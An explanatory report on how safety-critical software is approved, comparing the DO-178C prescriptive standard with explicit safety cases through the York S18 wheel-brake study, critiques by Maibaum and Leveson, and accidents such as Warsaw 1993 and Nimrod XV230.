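# Ibrahim Habli on safety arguments and prescriptive software certification

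## How safety-critical software is approved

Safety-critical software is software whose failure could injure or kill people, such as the programs that control an aircraft's brakes or shut down a nuclear reactor. In 2013 Richard Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli, Tim Kelly and John McDermid of the University of York compared two ways of justifying trust in such software: complying with a detailed standard, and presenting an explicit argument that the software is safe. After working through an aircraft wheel-braking system, they concluded that the two complement each other, and that compliance leaves unstated why its evidence shows the software is safe.

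Habli is Professor of Safety-Critical Systems at the University of York and directs a £16 million doctoral programme in safe AI, according to his staff page, *Prof Ibrahim Habli*. Another York profile, *Professor Ibrahim Habli*, also lists him as Research Director of the university's Centre for Assuring Autonomy.

### Why testing cannot settle the question

Engineers can measure the reliability of most hardware because tests and industry databases show how fast parts corrode and wear out. Software does not wear out. It fails when an input exposes a mistake in the specification or design that has been in the program from the start. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a failure rate still makes sense for software, because the surrounding system delivers inputs in an unpredictable order and some of them will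 trigger a fault.

Aviation rules require that a failure which could prevent safe flight and landing be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operational life of all aircraft of a type (Rushby 2015, *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*). For software whose failure could contribute to such an event, engineers take this to mean fewer than one failure in a billion flying hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate rates of only 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per hour, which are at least 100,000 times too high (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly 2010, *Software safety*).

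More testing will not close this gap, because the tests would take too long. Suppose the software fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is then e^(−λt). To say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that software failing at rate λ would have at most a 5% chance of surviving it. That means e^(−λt) ≤ 0.05, so λt must be at least ln 20, or about 3. For λ = 10⁻⁹, the run must last about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years for a single copy. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the general rule as 3 × 10ˣ failure-free hours for a rate of 10⁻ˣ per hour, with 4.6 in place of 3 for 99% confidence.

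Testing many copies at once shortens the wait, but ten thousand copies would still take about 34 years. Butler and Finelli doubted that testers of expensive fault-tolerant systems could often afford more than ten. For ten copies and a stricter target of a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure over a ten-hour mission, they calculated that the first failure would be expected after 114,155 years. (The figure is the same for one copy at 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is how Habli and colleagues quote it.) Butler and Finelli also examined a method in which testers remove bugs one by one and extrapolate from the improvement. For six experimental programs, finding the last bug that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

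Even these figures hold only under ideal conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the test must catch every failure and that inputs in future use must follow exactly the same distribution as those in the test. They describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not rely on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, go further and reject most statistical treatment of software failure. They give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a fault, then failed on 29 February 2020. Ladkin and Littlewood's condition on inputs rules out such a case, but they could not see how anyone would show that the condition holds for something as complex as an operating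 system. The two camps therefore disagree about theory but largely agree that, in practice, running hours alone are not enough to certify the most critical software. Littlewood and Strigini had already observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that developers do not usually supply a rigorous demonstration for software in the most critical roles.

Approval depends on someone deciding which indirect evidence is sufficient. This evidence includes reviews, analyses, records of how the developers worked, and tests far shorter than would be needed to show directly that the software is safe enough.

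### The prescriptive standard: DO-178C

In civil aviation, a committee decides in advance which objectives software developers must meet. RTCA, an American standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE published the first version of the guidance, DO-178, in 1982 and completed the current one, DO-178C, in 2011. The same text is called ED-12C in Europe. Before applying it, engineers assess the worst effect a software malfunction could have on the aircraft. That effect determines the software level, which determines the list of objectives.

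| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives requiring independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: significant loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: slight loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew | 26 | 2 |
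| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Independence means that someone other than the person who wrote an item must check it. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, so most of its additional rigour comes from independent checking.

The objectives concern the products of development. For instance, the software's high-level requirements must be verifiable and agree with the requirements of the wider system. Developers must also keep a record that links each requirement, in both directions, to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it. At Level A, they must verify any machine code that they cannot trace to the source code.

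Early in the project, the developer submits a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification to the authority. It describes the software, its level, the intended development process and how the developer plans to meet the objectives. At the end, the developer submits a Software Accomplishment Summary, which describes what was done, any departures from the plan and the known problems that remain, and includes a statement of compliance. This process does not produce a failure rate for the software. DO-178C states, in a passage that Daniels and Tudor quote, that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software".

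Earlier safety rules were far more prescriptive than DO-178C. Rushby gives the example of a requirement that engineers drill rivet holes rather than punch them. DO-178C leaves the choice of programming language, tools and working methods largely to the developer. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), records that the terms of reference for the committee that wrote DO-178C called for an "objective-based approach".

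DO-178C is also not strictly compulsory. The European regulator's guidance, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, recognises it as "an acceptable means of compliance", and the FAA also accepts other means. But an applicant who chooses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the assigned level. The standard is therefore prescriptive to a degree, since it specifies what developers must show but leaves them much more freedom in how they work.

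DO-178C lets a developer substitute another method, but the developer must give a rationale showing that it will still meet the safety objectives. The standard mentions an assurance case as one way to present that rationale. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has some required property. Rushby points out that the rationale is hard to write because DO-178C does not explain its methods, although a companion volume, DO-248C, does contain a brief rationale. He also quotes Leslie Johnson of Boeing, who wrote that people generally failed to understand why the requirements in the 1985 version of the standard existed.

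### The safety case

A safety case is an assurance case whose claim is that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The practice developed in the British nuclear industry, which, according to Rushby, has used safety cases for reactor designs since the 1950s, following the 1957 accident at Windscale. Legislation introduced in 1965 made them mandatory.

These early cases were narratives about a design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s Britain considered adopting an American type of reactor that relied more heavily on computers, including for emergency shutdown. Engineers had no good way to fit computers into the narrative, so they required an explicit argument connecting the evidence with the safety goals.

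British regulators took up the wider idea in other industries. A government committee under Lord Robens argued in 1972 that those who create risks should be responsible for controlling them, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the official inquiry recommended goal-based safety cases for the offshore industry, partly to stop companies from treating safety as a checklist.

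In 1995 Wilson, Kelly and McDermid reported that they had always had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to extract the argument. Kelly's doctoral thesis at York, *Arguing Safety* (1998), gave what became a standard definition: a safety case should set out "a clear, comprehensive and defensible argument" for regarding the system as safe enough to use in a given setting.

UK Defence Standard 00-56, which governs safety in British military systems, is the usual example of a goal-based standard. It sets a few high-level objectives, including that the developer produce a safety argument in proportion to the system's risk. Its definition of a safety case requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Holloway and Graydon object to putting those adjectives in a definition, because a document can be a safety case and still be a bad one.

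Goal-based regimes also use detailed standards. *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?* notes that UK nuclear operators must produce safety cases under licence conditions that set high-level goals, but the principles for assessing those cases call for compliance with appropriate standards wherever reliability depends significantly on software.

A safety case has three parts. The claim is what the developer wants the reader to accept. The evidence is facts about the system, such as test results, analyses and records of known hazards. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually through a chain of smaller claims. Prescriptive standards generally specify only the evidence.

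Kelly and other researchers at York developed the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to show the argument as a diagram. Each claim is a "goal", drawn as a rectangle. A "strategy", drawn as a parallelogram, explains how the author has divided a goal into sub-goals. The author continues dividing until each sub-goal is supported by a "solution", a circle that refers to an item of evidence. Other symbols record the context in which a claim holds and the assumptions behind it. A diamond beneath a goal marks it as unfinished.

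Habli and colleagues illustrate the notation with an air-to-air missile. The software must not contribute to a premature launch, and the target probability is 2 × 10⁻⁸. Their strategy is to build two interlock components in different ways, so that a fault in one does not necessarily defeat the other. Each component then has to meet a less demanding target, though nobody can say precisely how much less. The benefit of having two components depends on a further claim in the diagram.

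An author writing in prose could easily pass over that claim, which is hard to support. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Daniels and Tudor describe, independently written programs failed on the same tests substantially more often than expected. The diagram gives reviewers a specific place to challenge the claim, though it does not prove the claim.

### The inductive gap

The missile example is part of a broader criticism of prescriptive standards, which Habli and colleagues begin by distinguishing integrity from assurance. They use integrity to mean how often a safety function will fail, which involves chance in the world. Assurance is the confidence that someone can justify in a claim about it, which is limited by what people know. Systems engineers give the software an integrity target, such as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Nobody can demonstrate that figure, so the standard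 instead requires a rigorous development process, with more rigour for stricter targets.

Habli and colleagues call the step from following the process to meeting the target a "large inductive gap". An inductive argument makes its conclusion probable without guaranteeing it, and almost all safety arguments are of this kind. A developer who complies with the standard has good grounds for saying that the team followed the process and that its outputs, such as test results, are trustworthy. Compliance does not show that a particular function will fail as rarely as it must, because sound tests may have little bearing on the failure that matters. Habli and colleagues cite a 2001 assessment by McDermid, which found that the evidence did not support the assumption that processes for higher levels produce software with lower failure rates, though McDermid did not regard the assessment as conclusive.

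Their remedy is to add a second layer of argument, about the product. In the missile case, black-box testing (which checks outputs against inputs without looking inside the program) and a mathematical analysis of the component's possible states support the claim about each interlock. Process evidence is then needed only to show why a reader should trust those results. This includes evidence that the testers were competent and independent of the designers, that the test cases covered every safety requirement, and that the team ran them on the final code and the real hardware. The more confidence the argument requires in an item of evidence, the more rigorous the process behind it has to be.

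This only partly closes the gap. Habli and colleagues accept that judging an inductive argument will always be subjective, which leaves room for the biases that critics of safety cases stress. Their paper offers reasoning and a worked example but no data showing that software approved this way fails less often. Their objection to relying on process alone is still practical, because when a systems engineer asks whether the software meets its safety target, a software engineer who has followed a prescriptive standard can answer only that the team carried out the process for that level.

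## The case for adding a safety argument to compliance

The 2013 York study tried both approaches on the software that controls the wheel brakes of the S18, a fictional airliner. SAE, an engineering society that publishes design guidance for civil aviation, uses the S18 as a worked example that exposes no manufacturer's secrets. *Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System*, by Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, describes a later version, which carries 300 to 350 passengers and brakes on eight wheels. The pilot's pedals send an electrical signal to a computer, which works out a brake command for each wheel and corrects it for skidding. If the main hydraulic circuit loses pressure, a valve switches to a second circuit that the pedals operate mechanically.

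### From the hazard to the evidence

The safety argument starts from a hazard, loss of braking. In the version that Bozzano and colleagues analysed, the loss of all wheel braking during landing or a rejected take-off must be "extremely remote". Engineers draw a fault tree, which traces the hazard back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Some branches end in a failed pump or a stuck valve, and one ends in the software failing to give a braking command when braking is required.

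The study addresses that failure with a software safety requirement, SSR1. Naming the failure first matters because developers often write safety requirements without saying what the software could do wrong. *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* (Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues, 2011) describes how a York team met this problem with a driverless vehicle. One requirement was for the vehicle to keep to its last good path if it lost its GPS signal, but the requirement did not mention software or a collision. The team restated the danger as software failing to plan a safe path when GPS is lost or blocked, and could then build an argument about the software.

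SSR1 next has to survive its translation into a design. Someone must decide which pedal signals the program reads, how it treats a faulty sensor and which module issues the command. The York catalogue, a set of templates for safety arguments, poses the same four questions at every level of design:

- Does the software meet the safety requirement?
- Does the requirement, as restated at this level, keep the meaning of the one above it?
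- Has the design introduced any hazardous errors?
- Has anyone worked out how this design could fail dangerously, and dealt with it?

For SSR1, tests supply evidence on the first question and analysis of the code helps with the third. A hazard study addresses the fourth. Engineers go through the design and ask what would happen if, for example, a command were missing, late or wrong.

The second question is easy to neglect. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly illustrate it with a fatal accident in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*. On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, failed to slow down and hit an embankment, killing two of the 70 people on board. The software had to prevent the spoilers and thrust reversers from deploying in the air, where deployment could be catastrophic. In simplified form, its detailed rule allowed the spoilers to deploy only if each main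 landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. It allowed the reversers to deploy only if the weight condition held.

The crew had banked the aircraft to allow for a crosswind but met a tailwind, so it touched down on one landing gear. The wheel slid on the wet runway instead of spinning up to speed. Although the aircraft was on the ground, neither condition held, and the pilots could not override the software.

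The program did what its specification required, so testing it against that specification would not have exposed the problem. A safety argument would have included a claim that the rule about weight and wheel speed was met exactly when the aircraft was on the ground. A reviewer could have challenged that claim, but would still have had to think of a banked landing on a flooded runway.

### Why anyone should trust the evidence

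The York method supports each item of evidence with process evidence, as in the missile example. The process evidence goes in a separate argument, so a reader can follow the reasoning about braking without stopping to consider the testers' qualifications.

Even a mathematical proof needs such backing. Habli and colleagues point out that proofs can contain mistakes, automated provers can have flaws, and the mathematical model may not match the running system.

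The York catalogue's second case study, of a safety-critical avionics system, shows how good evidence can fail to support a safety claim. A component called the Safety Monitor blocked any output that would violate formally defined safety properties. The developers planned to test its smaller units against the design specification. Even careful tests could show only that the units matched the design, and nobody had shown that the design captured the safety properties. The planned code analysis had a similar weakness, since it would check the code against annotations that someone still had to compare with the original properties.

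The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain divides the risk between two separate reactor protection systems, one computerised and one hard-wired, much as the missile divides it between two interlocks. Engineers judged that the two systems would fail independently, so the computerised system's software needed less evidence than it would have needed alone.

### The same software under DO-178C

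The study assigns level A to the brake computer's command channel, which produces the braking command, and level B to the monitor channel, which checks it. Two objectives apply only to level A, and one of them concerns test coverage.

Test coverage measures how thoroughly a set of tests has exercised a program. Under DO-178C, testers derive their tests from the requirements and then check which parts of the code those tests reached. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the criteria for the previous edition, DO-178B, and DO-178C kept them. At levels A to C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At levels A and B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false (decision coverage). Only level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), under which the tests must show that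 each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Suppose, in an example invented for this report, that software commands braking if "(pedal pressed and sensor valid) or automatic braking armed". This rule has three conditions, and four tests are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | Pedal pressed | Sensor valid | Automatic braking armed | Correct result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
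| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Brake |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Do not brake |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Do not brake |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Brake |

Tests 1 and 2 alone achieve decision coverage, because one makes the program brake and the other does not. But both would still pass if the programmer had made the serious error of forgetting to check the sensor. Test 3 would catch that mistake, and test 4 would catch a program that ignored automatic braking. In the full set, each condition has a pair of tests that isolates its effect: tests 1 and 2 differ only in the pedal, tests 1 and 3 only in the sensor, and tests 3 and 4 only in automatic braking.

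Exhaustive testing of three conditions would try all 2³ = 8 combinations. The number doubles with each added condition, whereas MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests for n conditions. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a count of the logical expressions in five level A systems from 1995. Most expressions had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. At 100 tests a second, trying every combination of 36 conditions would take about 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

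The program could pass all eight tests and the brakes could still be dangerous, because coverage shows how well the tests have compared the code with the rule, not whether the rule is safe. In test 3, the pilot presses the pedal, but the sensor has failed and the program withholds the brakes, as the rule requires. Unless another part of the aircraft takes over, this is the failure the safety argument began with. The other half of the rule is also unsafe. Pilots arm automatic braking before they land, and this program would then command the brakes while the aircraft was still in the air.

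Coverage has a different purpose, which DO-178C serves well. Measuring it reveals code that no requirement called for. Such code could do something dangerous, and tests written from requirements may never reach it. Hayhurst and colleagues also explain that testers should not fill the gaps by writing tests from the code, because those tests cannot reveal that the programmer left a requirement out.

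### How much of the evidence compliance supplies

The York authors mapped the evidence in their safety argument to what DO-178C requires, and the mapping suggests that compliance can provide all the evidence the argument uses. The match is mostly straightforward because the tests, reviews and tracing records that DO-178C requires already provide much of the evidence for the SSR1 argument.

One weakness in the claim of full coverage is that the study's fault tree lies outside DO-178C. Safety engineers produce it under separate guidance when they assess the whole aircraft, and software developers receive the results as requirements and a software level. A properly run aircraft programme will therefore have evidence linking loss of braking to SSR1, but complying with DO-178C does not produce that evidence. DO-178C does require developers to report back to the safety engineers any new requirement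 that comes from a design decision rather than from a higher-level requirement.

The system analysis can also be wrong. SAE's example document develops the S18's brakes through four successive designs. Bozzano and colleagues modelled them mathematically and found that a badly placed accumulator, a reserve of hydraulic pressure, could cause unintended braking. SAE's document reported the problem only in the third design, but the second had it too. Software that complied perfectly with DO-178C would not have fixed this fault, and a safety argument that relied on the original analysis would have repeated the mistake.

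DO-178C also does not require a hazard analysis of the software itself. A developer may do one anyway, and an alert reviewer may notice the same dangers, but a developer can meet every objective without one. In August 2005 a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur gave its crew false indications, and its autopilot made dangerous movements. One of the plane's accelerometers had failed four years earlier, and the software had correctly switched to a backup. But the design did not preserve the record of that failure after a restart, so when the backup also failed, the software went back to using the broken accelerometer. The crew disconnected the autopilot and returned safely.

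A hazard study of what information the program would have after a restart might have revealed this. The avionics team in the York case study had analysed the software's overall architecture for new ways it could fail, though in a fairly unstructured way. The argument templates showed that the team needed to do similar analysis at other levels of the design. DO-178C therefore allows all the evidence in the S18 argument but does not require all of it.

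### The five criteria

The study compared the two approaches on clarity, rationale, amenability to review, predictability and effort. The safety argument does best on rationale. In it, the developer explains why a particular test matters to braking, whereas someone reading a list of objectives has to work that out. Holloway and Graydon, for example, later had to reconstruct the reasoning behind DO-178C. The safety argument is also clearer for someone who wants to know how the developer has dealt with one hazard, but DO-178C is clearer for a developer who wants to know what to produce.

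An explicit argument gives an assessor specific claims to challenge, but it also demands more of the assessor. Habli and colleagues accepted in 2010 that certification authorities would have to look for bad reasoning and contrary evidence, which takes different skills from auditing compliance. They wanted guidelines with examples from successful safety cases, but recognised that these might be slow to appear because real cases contain commercially sensitive information and many developers would treat any published example as a required format.

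DO-178C is more predictable. Applicants know the objectives at the start, whereas an argument that looks sufficient to its author may fail to convince the authority. The York researchers reply that standard templates reduce this risk by exposing gaps early. The catalogue's case studies give some support, because both teams found weaknesses in time to act on them. But one team examined a single hazard of a prototype, and the other worked on a system early in its development. Neither case shows that a regulator would decide sooner or more consistently. The York researchers concluded that the templates were fairly easy to understand, but reported that people new to the approach had difficulty applying them.

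A safety argument takes work to write and review, and an applicant who chooses DO-178C still has to meet every objective. But the avionics developers said the exercise had shown them that they gave much of their attention to general assurance activities rather than to specific ways their software could contribute to a hazard. An argument might therefore help a team use its time better. The S18 cannot show whether the time saved would outweigh the added work, because nobody built its software under both approaches and counted the hours.

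### Two ways to combine them

One way to combine the approaches is to keep DO-178C as the basis for approval and add a safety argument that explains how the resulting evidence supports requirements such as SSR1. This requires the least change from developers and regulators, and it would expose missing evidence such as the software hazard study. But a team might write the argument at the end to justify work it has already done, when changing the design would be expensive.

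The other approach is to start with the safety argument and use DO-178C's processes to produce the evidence it needs. This is closer to what Habli and colleagues proposed in 2010, when they objected to a "one size fits all" process. It also requires more of the regulator, who would have to accept a developer's reasons for doing more work in one place and less in another.

### Limits of the study

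The comparison rests on one example worked through from a specification. Nobody built the brakes, submitted them for approval or flew them. The safety case is also partial, so it is not evidence of how readable a complete one would be, with many hazards and perhaps hundreds of claims. Clarity and effort are the criteria most likely to worsen as an argument grows.

The authors were also judging a method they had helped to develop. They consulted two assessors and five developers about the criteria but did not ask them to check the results. The practitioners' answers give some reason to think the criteria were sensible, but the verdicts are the authors' own. This problem affects the finding on rationale least, because anyone can check whether DO-178C gives reasons for its objectives. Checking the findings on predictability and effort would require records from real certification projects.

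## The case for prescriptive standards, and the evidence on both sides

Under the York approach, an assessor has to judge an argument that one developer has written about one system. Tom Maibaum, Alan Wassyng, Mark Lawford and Hans Bherer of McMaster University in Canada think mature engineering professions protect the public better, with detailed rules for each kind of product.

### A building code for software

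Maibaum, Wassyng and colleagues (2010), in *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases*, take the Canadian standard for concrete buildings as their model. For thin shells, such as curved roofs, it requires concrete with a compressive strength of at least 20 megapascals at 28 days. For a footing, it specifies how engineers must calculate the moment that the forces exert and which simplifying assumptions they may make. Inspectors can check all this against ordinary scientific measurements, so the verdict should not depend on the inspector.

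Maibaum and colleagues borrow the term "normal design" for this kind of work, in which engineers rely on established methods and standard analyses. In "radical design", part of the established method is missing, perhaps because the technology is untried. They believe software engineers have avoided developing a culture of normal design, and that safety cases encourage them to keep avoiding it.

Regulators' assessors become expert at judging evidence and arguments by seeing the same types repeatedly. They have little chance to do so when they face hundreds of one-off safety cases, and their decisions become unpredictable. Maibaum and colleagues accept that templates may help, "but probably not enough". Templates were York's own remedy, but Habli, Alexander and Hawkins acknowledge in *Safety Cases* (2021) that engineers have reported very little reuse of them, particularly between organisations,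 mainly because so few people publish their experiences.

Maibaum and colleagues complain that software standards are generic, concentrate on process and specify almost nothing about the product. They like safety cases as a way to structure an argument, but they want software rules as specific as the rules for concrete. They acknowledge that civil engineers can prescribe such rules because they have tested theories and agreed measurements, while software engineers have very few accepted measures of product quality and base most of their standards on anecdote. The argument is therefore a good reason to develop detailed rules for familiar kinds of software, but a weaker reason to prefer existing standards such as DO-178C.

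### Leveson's objection to arguing for safety

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, limits the term "safety case" to an argument for why a system is safe. She objects to asking for such an argument because, as her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* explain, people who set out to prove that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and interpret what they find as support for that conclusion. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Since an author can always find some evidence of safety, a persuasive argument may reveal little about the system.

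In *NYTimes*, a mailing-list discussion of a newspaper article, Leveson (2014) argued that a prescribed process avoids the problem because developers who must follow it do not choose which information to give the regulator. She also doubted that the United States could find, or would pay for, enough regulators able to evaluate any argument a company might submit. After calls from companies and government staff about her paper, she concluded that some of the firms promoting safety cases hoped to avoid the rigorous hazard analysis that existing rules required.

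Les Chambers, who had written a safety case for an underground railway in Asia, replied that any developer who reports to a regulator can select the facts. Records may show that a review took place without showing whether it was done well. In the same discussion, Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who approve aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf would not have the same bias. These replies show that prescription does not eliminate confirmation bias. Under DO-178C, people still choose the test cases and decide whether a requirement is accurate. But a fixed list of objectives does limit what a developer can leave out unnoticed, and the standard's requirement for independent checking is a further safeguard.

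Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster, offers a different defence in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepts that the bias is important and explains that British and Australian offshore regulators challenge safety cases rigorously for that reason. His answer depends on a capable regulator, which Leveson fears the United States would lack.

They also disagree about accident records. Leveson wrote in a 2011 paper that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gave no source and that North Sea data do not support her claim. The figures he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime began, so they cannot show what changed when it was introduced. By 2014 Leveson herself was warning against linking national accident rates to styles of regulation.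 She pointed out that Britain's good workplace safety record predated its safety cases by at least a century.

Her preferred example is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which has an exceptional record and does not use safety cases. Wilkinson replies that one organisation runs a few classes of similar submarine, whereas many companies run offshore installations that differ widely in design and risk. This contrast fits the distinction between normal and radical design, since detailed rules work best when each new product closely resembles the last.

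York researchers have since tried to build doubt into the method. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) has the author write one layer of claims, look for reasons they might be wrong, and deal with those challenges before writing the next layer. Independent reviewers examine the result, and the team returns to it whenever the system or its use changes. Hawkins applies the method to an insulin pump. The top claim, that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, depends on claims about low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. A sceptic might ask whether this list of hazards is complete.

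The method addresses Leveson's complaint in principle, but the same person still writes the claims and looks for objections to them. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Hawkins illustrates his method with one simplified example and does not measure whether it reduces bias.

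### Whether a standard may leave its reasons unstated

York's main complaint about DO-178C was that developers and assessors cannot see why its objectives make software safe. Holloway and Graydon tested this by trying to write down the standard's implicit argument. They kept to its wording, did not guess at unstated reasons, and finished the reconstruction before judging it.

At level D, the lowest level with any objectives, the top claim is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. Two claims support it:

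- The software's high-level requirements properly reflect the system requirements that engineers have allocated to the software.
- The finished code properly implements those high-level requirements.

Both are claims about correctness. They support a conclusion about safety only on the assumption that a separate system safety process has supplied requirements that make the software safe if it meets them. A second argument, like York's separate argument about process, covers confidence in the evidence, including planning, checks on the testing, and control of software versions. Everything that level A adds to level B belongs to this second argument.

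The reconstruction partly answers York's complaint that DO-178C omits hazard analysis, because another team is supposed to do that work. Holloway and Graydon remark that some critics of the standard seem unaware of this. But the arrangement depends on the other team's work. If the safety engineers assign too low a software level, critical errors are more likely to go undetected. Holloway and Graydon also question whether the two processes can stay separate as software takes over more functions and becomes more closely tied to the rest of the aircraft.

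The reconstruction supports York's point about the missing reasons. At level D, reviewers must show that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, can be traced back to them, and are accurate and consistent. Neither DO-178C nor its companion volume explains why these three things are enough. Holloway and Graydon could write only that showing them "is sufficient for Level D software", which restates the rule. The committee behind DO-178C had already tried to compile a full rationale. Its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they agreed little about why, and even less about why an objective should apply at one level and not another.

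A defender of prescription could find this reassuring. Experts can recognise a useful rule without agreeing on why it works, and a committee that had to settle every reason first might never have published a standard. The missing reasons mainly cause difficulty for developers who want to substitute another method. Holloway and Graydon suggest that they may also help explain why applicants report differences between assessors. If so, DO-178C is less repeatable than a building code. Researchers could test this by giving assessors the same project records, with written reasons for half of them, and comparing how often each group reaches the same decision.

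The FAA had begun to explore a middle course by the time Holloway and Graydon reported in January 2018. Their reconstruction contributed to the first draft of the "overarching properties", a minimal set that could become the basis of an optional alternative route to approval. Researchers were using an assurance case approach to work out how to judge whether a product has them. Such a route would make the reasoning that the York researchers want to see central to approval, while developers who prefer DO-178C could still use it.

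### Failures that each approach misses

In August 2005, the crew of Malaysia Airlines Flight 124, a Boeing 777, received false indications after leaving Perth. Chris Johnson and Michael Holloway analysed the incident in 2007. As with the Warsaw landing, tests that followed the specification could not reveal the specification's flaw, and this is the weakness in the reconstructed DO-178C argument.

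A safety case can fail just as badly. On 2 September 2006, the British air force's Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel reached a hot pipe after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers.

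The Nimrod safety case cost more than £400,000 and took nearly four years, according to the inquiry's findings, quoted by the London Review of Books in *Normalisation of Deviance*. Those involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, says that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part in the work. Officials signed off the safety case at a PowerPoint session, when 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or poorly controlled. The safety case also did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay where the fire started.

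That 40% is some evidence against York's claim that an explicit argument is easier to challenge, because the Nimrod's reviewers accepted the record despite its large gaps. Haddon-Cave also warns that diagrams can dazzle readers. He had seen GSN charts yards long, and he quotes Habli and Kelly's own caution that such pictures can create "an illusion of truth".

Critics have made the Nimrod inquiry sound more hostile to safety cases than it was. Leveson states in her slides that the inquiry placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave lists seven factors, including the safety case, a dangerous design from the 1960s, decades of fuel leaks that raised no alarm, and budget cuts. He concluded that safety cases had become "positively dangerous" by lulling people into a false sense of security. But he also found that a competent one would have saved the aircraft,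 and he recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep them in a shorter form. He wanted the military to write them itself, with a major role for front-line staff, and to call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety.

Nimrod is also an unusual test, because its safety case was written decades after the aircraft was designed. Two of the 2013 study's authors, McDermid and Kelly, had told the Nimrod inquiry that it was counterproductive to reconstruct the case that engineers should have written at the start. The delay is only a partial excuse, however. Witnesses at an earlier inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, had already complained of bureaucratic safety cases, outside consultants and auditors who followed paper trails. Because the same faults appeared in two industries, it is hard to blame them on one incompetent team.

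In both accidents the weak point was how hazards were handled, and following a list of objectives or structuring an argument is not enough to find a hazard. Leveson proposes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe commands and missing feedback even where no component has failed. She reports that STPA revealed so many ways an American missile defence system might launch by accident that its deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of those scenarios every component was working as intended. Like the York authors, she is assessing a method she helped to create. A regulator could require STPA under either approach.

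Two accidents cannot show how often each approach fails. To find out, investigators would have to classify many incidents from both kinds of regime by whether they arose from overlooked hazards, coding errors or arguments that nobody challenged. Graydon and Holloway's *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* cites some evidence that faulty requirements are a bigger problem than faulty implementation. If that is right, DO-178C's strength, checking code against its requirements, addresses the smaller problem.

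### Evidence that either approach makes systems safer

In a 2017 NASA report, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill examined what it would mean for assurance cases to "work". According to a 2021 paper by Habli and colleagues, the report identified seven claims that supporters make, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, allocate responsibility better and offer an efficient path to certification. The report's evidence came entirely from published literature and interviews. Interviews can establish that engineers find assurance cases useful, but not that the resulting systems have fewer accidents.

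The best support that Wilkinson cites, a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, has the same limitation because it dealt with perceived benefits. The review found "good support" for the view that Britain's offshore safety case rules improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before writing a safety case. Views on safety culture were mixed, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. Wilkinson accepts that rigorous studies are scarce.

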